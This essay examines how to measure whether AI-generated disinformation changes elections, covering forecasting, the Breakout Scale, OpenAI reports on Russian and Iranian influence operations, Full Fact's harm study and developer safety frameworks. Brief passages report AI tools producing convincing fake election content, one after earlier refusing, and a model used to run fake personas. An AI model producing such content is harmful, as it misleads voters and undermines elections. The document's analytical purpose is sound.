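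Every row assumes a one-sided campaign in all 200 elections, which is unrealistic, so the totals are probably too high for the shifts shown. Fewer but much stronger campaigns could produce the same totals.

The last column also depends on the risks being independent across elections. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI disinformation is powerful enough to change one election in ten, and a 90% chance that it never changes any. The average risk per election is still 1%, and the expected number of changed results is still two. But the chance of at least one changed result is only about 10%, because the technique either changes about 20 results or changes none. Uncertainty about whether AI persuasion works outside experiments is partly shared across elections in this way, so the 87% is less secure than the average of two.

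### Two common inferences

If investigators would rarely find proof that disinformation had changed an election, the lack of proof is little reason to think the risk is small, though people often cite it as one. For example, if they would find proof in 5% of cases and disinformation has changed two results, the chance that both remain unproved is 0.95², or 90%. Someone who initially thought that two changed results and none were equally likely should then lower the probability of two only from 50% to 47%.

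The lack of a proven case makes frequent large effects unlikely. If AI disinformation regularly moved margins by 10 points, polls and panel surveys would have picked it up. But the lack of a proven case is almost no evidence about shifts of a few tenths of a point.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an operation worked because it took place. Wanless (2020) observed in *On Disinformation* that the effects of an influence operation are hard to measure even when there is evidence of who ran it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators of Chinese origin who tried to exploit Americans' worries about data centres and energy prices, but OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had meaningfully spread beyond its own activity.

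Published cases are also a selective sample because they include only operations that somebody caught. Companies may catch clumsy operations more easily than skilful ones. If so, a record full of failures would understate what undetected operations achieve, though it would not show that they achieve anything.

### Questions that forecasters can be scored on

A forecasting tournament could not score answers to the question "Will AI disinformation change an election?" A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. But nobody can observe how the election would have gone without the disinformation, so there is no 1 or 0 to compare with the forecast.

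A forecasting tournament could let a panel of judges decide from news reports whether disinformation changed an outcome, but then forecasters would be predicting what commentators believe. Some journalists wrote that a fake recording had swung Slovakia's 2023 election, and a panel might have accepted that without good evidence.

These questions have answers that judges could check:

| Question | What it leaves out |
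|---|---|
| Before polls close in the 2028 US presidential election, will X show more than 10 million views for a video that two named fact-checkers have identified as AI-made? | Whether the viewers could vote, believed the video or changed their minds |
| Will a named, pre-registered study find that a disinformation event shifted vote choice, with a 95% interval that excludes zero? | Events outside the study, effects too small for its sample, and whether the shift was larger than the margin |
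| Will a national court annul a national election before 2030 and cite AI-generated content in its reasons? | Changed results that courts let stand, and annulments where the winner would have been the same |

A study is pre-registered if the researchers publish their methods before they see the data. The question also has to specify which study it is about, because if researchers ran 20 independent studies of events that had no effect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one produced a 95% interval excluding zero.

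Whether a court annulled an election is the easiest question to settle, but it is the least informative about votes. Courts can annul an election without finding that anything changed the result, as a Romanian court did.

Forecasters could also predict the inputs to the calculation, such as how many of the next 50 national elections will be decided by less than half a percentage point, or how far a particular experiment will move opinion. A good record on those questions would be a reason to take a forecaster's estimate of the total more seriously, even though that estimate can never be scored.

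### A scale that measures spread

Investigators who expose an operation usually want to say within days how serious it was. Many use the scale from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020.

| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
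| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplified it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplified it |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or included a call for violence |

Brookings presents the scale as a way to measure an operation's impact without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour. This makes the scale practical, because anyone can check where a story appeared, and different investigators can compare their cases on the same day. The Council on Foreign Relations more accurately describes it as a measure of reach. EU DisinfoLab compared several such frameworks and found that they use different terms for impact, including "effect" and "effectiveness", so two reports of high impact may not mean the same thing.

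A higher category does not necessarily mean more changed votes. A story that stays in one Facebook group would be in Category 1 even if it kept 500 people at home in a district with a margin of 300. An absurd story could reach Category 5 because a celebrity shared it as a joke. The response to an operation can also raise its category. A government's denial counts as evidence that a rumour broke out, even if the denial is so effective that nobody believes the rumour. Romania's TikTok campaign would presumably belong in Category 6 because a court annulled an election over it, whether or not it had won Georgescu enough votes to reach the run-off.

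*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works badly for those that don't need a large audience. It cites a service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025, which used the company's Claude model to run fake social media personas for paying clients. The paper proposes a framework that also covers private conversations between people and AI, membership of online communities, and information built into the models. Chatbots that quietly favoured one candidate, for example, could shift the margin by half a point without producing any public posts for an investigator to grade on the scale.

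A grade can also depend on evidence that later looks weak. In October 2024, OpenAI put an operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". When OpenAI (2025) looked again, the main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts seemed to have more than four retweets. The operation's YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared them.

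### OpenAI's report on Russian and Iranian operations

None of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) contains the company's first Category 5 operation.

That operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, was Russian and worked in Latin America. It ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. The centre's staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a fake audio clip from the May protests in Bolivia, in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied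 the claim.

The operators claimed to have sent schools in Peru a forged email from an education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to the nationalist Stepan Bandera. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026)).

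This is good evidence that the stories spread, but not that anyone in Bolivia or Peru changed their mind about Ukraine or their own government. Much of what OpenAI knows comes from progress reports that the operators wrote for their superiors with ChatGPT, and people who write such reports want to look successful. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned against taking their claims at face value.

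The Iranian operation used seven fake journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the operation's social media comments, which drew little response, in Category 2. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that, across its cases, campaigns that got stories into real news outlets reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

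Even if researchers could measure the effect of these operations, they would not know how much of it was due to AI. OpenAI said both closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Social Research Center's staff produced much of its material themselves. To estimate AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare each operation with the one the same people would have run without ChatGPT, which might have been slower or smaller but otherwise much the same.

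### Full Fact's classification of harms

Full Fact, with the University of Westminster, instead judges what effects each piece of content could have. Its report *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examines 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. People saw them tens of millions of times in total.

The analysts judged 94 of the 112 items to be substantively false or misleading, and the other 18 to be only narrowly inaccurate. They found a substantive potential for specific harm in 46 items (41%) and little or none in the other 66. Separating falsehood from harm is useful because at least 48 items were substantively false or misleading but had little or no potential for specific harm.

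The potential harms fall into eight categories, including unrest, abuse, financial loss, damage to health, and changes in political attitudes. Some are much easier to prove than others. The victim of a deepfake investment scam can show the loss on a bank statement, but a voter whose distrust of elections grew over two years cannot say which video caused it. Full Fact counts content that could contribute to harm through repeated exposure, so it can recognise cumulative harm that no single item caused.

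The classification does not measure how much harm happened, since an item can have substantive potential for harm even if everyone who saw it ignored it. The 41% is also not an estimate for AI misinformation in general, because Full Fact did not draw a representative sample.

Tests of what AI tools can produce are even weaker evidence of an effect. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, got convincing false election content from every image, video or audio tool it tested. In October 2026 Meta's AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved, and now responded to such prompts with cartoons. These results are useful for judging safeguards, but a convincing fake has to circulate before it can change any votes.

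### Rules that act on risk

Regulators could avoid the problem of proof by basing rules for AI developers on what a model can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition covers strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. A developer has to consider whether its model could enable this, even if no model has yet changed an election. However, the code sets no numerical limit, and each developer decides how much risk it will accept.

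OpenAI used to track persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes part of the highest threshold in the first version of the company's safety policy, which was content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief they would normally resist. A model that switched 3% of the voters it talked to could decide close elections while falling far short of that threshold.

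OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks it covers. The framework applies only to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and said it would handle the problem through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Under the framework, no level of persuasive ability delays a model's release. OpenAI can still ban a covert operation's accounts without showing that the operation changed any votes.

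Mowshowitz found the argument for the decision unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

Severity alone is a weak reason to exclude elections. By the end of 2018, the Brexit vote had reduced output by an estimated $50 billion to $70 billion a year. If AI decided a vote like that, the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars within several years. OpenAI has a better case for excluding elections under the other criteria, because campaigns could already persuade voters in 2021, and the harm from a changed election usually develops slowly enough for people to respond.

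OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still includes an "exploratory" threshold for manipulation. It covers a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the right concept for this problem because it multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, so two changed elections in 200 would count even if nobody could identify which two.

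Test results, expert judgement or other information can trigger an alert before a model reaches the threshold. Google then assesses how close the model is and plans a response. If the model does reach the threshold, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable, with a written safety case, before releasing the model to the public. Google gives no figure for "substantially" or "severe", so outsiders can't tell which result would stop a release.

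The tests are experiments on people. Google DeepMind (2026) records participants' attitudes and randomly assigns them to an AI told to steer them, an AI not told to do so, or a comparison group without AI. It then measures their attitudes and behaviour again. Such a test estimates how many people would change their minds or behaviour after talking to the steering AI, but not how many voters would talk to one.

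### What has to be ready before an event

After a surprise release, it is too late to find out what voters thought the day before. Eady and colleagues happened to have a suitable panel in 2016. A standing panel would remove the need for such luck by questioning some of its members every day and, with their permission, linking their answers to their social media accounts. When a fake video appeared, some members would have just answered, and researchers could question them again within days.

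Reducing the standard error of the 2016 estimate from about 0.59 points to 0.1 would take a panel of about 52,000 people instead of 1,496, if the design stayed the same. One national panel could serve many studies, which would spread the cost.

Platforms would also have to keep exposure logs of which posts they showed each account and when. Twitter's deletion of the Russian accounts' retweets left a gap in the 2017 study that nobody could fill later. Chatbot companies would similarly have to record how often users asked about a claim and what answer they received. Daily totals by district would reveal less about individuals than full histories, but researchers could not link them to the votes of panel members.

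In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Data Standoff*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform is established.
2. The regulator in the platform's country, often Ireland or the Netherlands, decides how the researchers would get the data and sends the platform a formal request.
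3. The platform agrees or proposes changes, and mediation may follow.
4. The platform provides the data.

Researchers must specify the data they want, but only the platform knows what it holds. They must also show that their project concerns a "systemic risk" to the EU, a term the law does not define. The law's examples include "actual or foreseeable" effects on elections, so researchers don't have to prove harm before they can study it. Goanta and colleagues, writing before anyone had much experience of the procedure, also worried that applications could overwhelm the Irish and Dutch regulators.

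They use Romania's 2024 presidential election to work out what data researchers should request, including records of coordinated accounts, undisclosed payments to influencers and the virtual gifts that viewers send during livestreams. Those records would help establish who promoted the candidate Călin Georgescu and how. To estimate how many votes the promotion won, researchers would also need to know which users saw it and link some of those users to a panel.

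Romania's court annulled the election 12 days after the first round, and a procedure with this many steps could hardly have produced an analysis in that time. Researchers would have to publish their methods and get approval before a campaign starts, and the platform would have to agree to preserve the categories of data they need. The right also applies only to risks in the EU, so researchers could not use it to find out how many Texans saw the video about Talarico.
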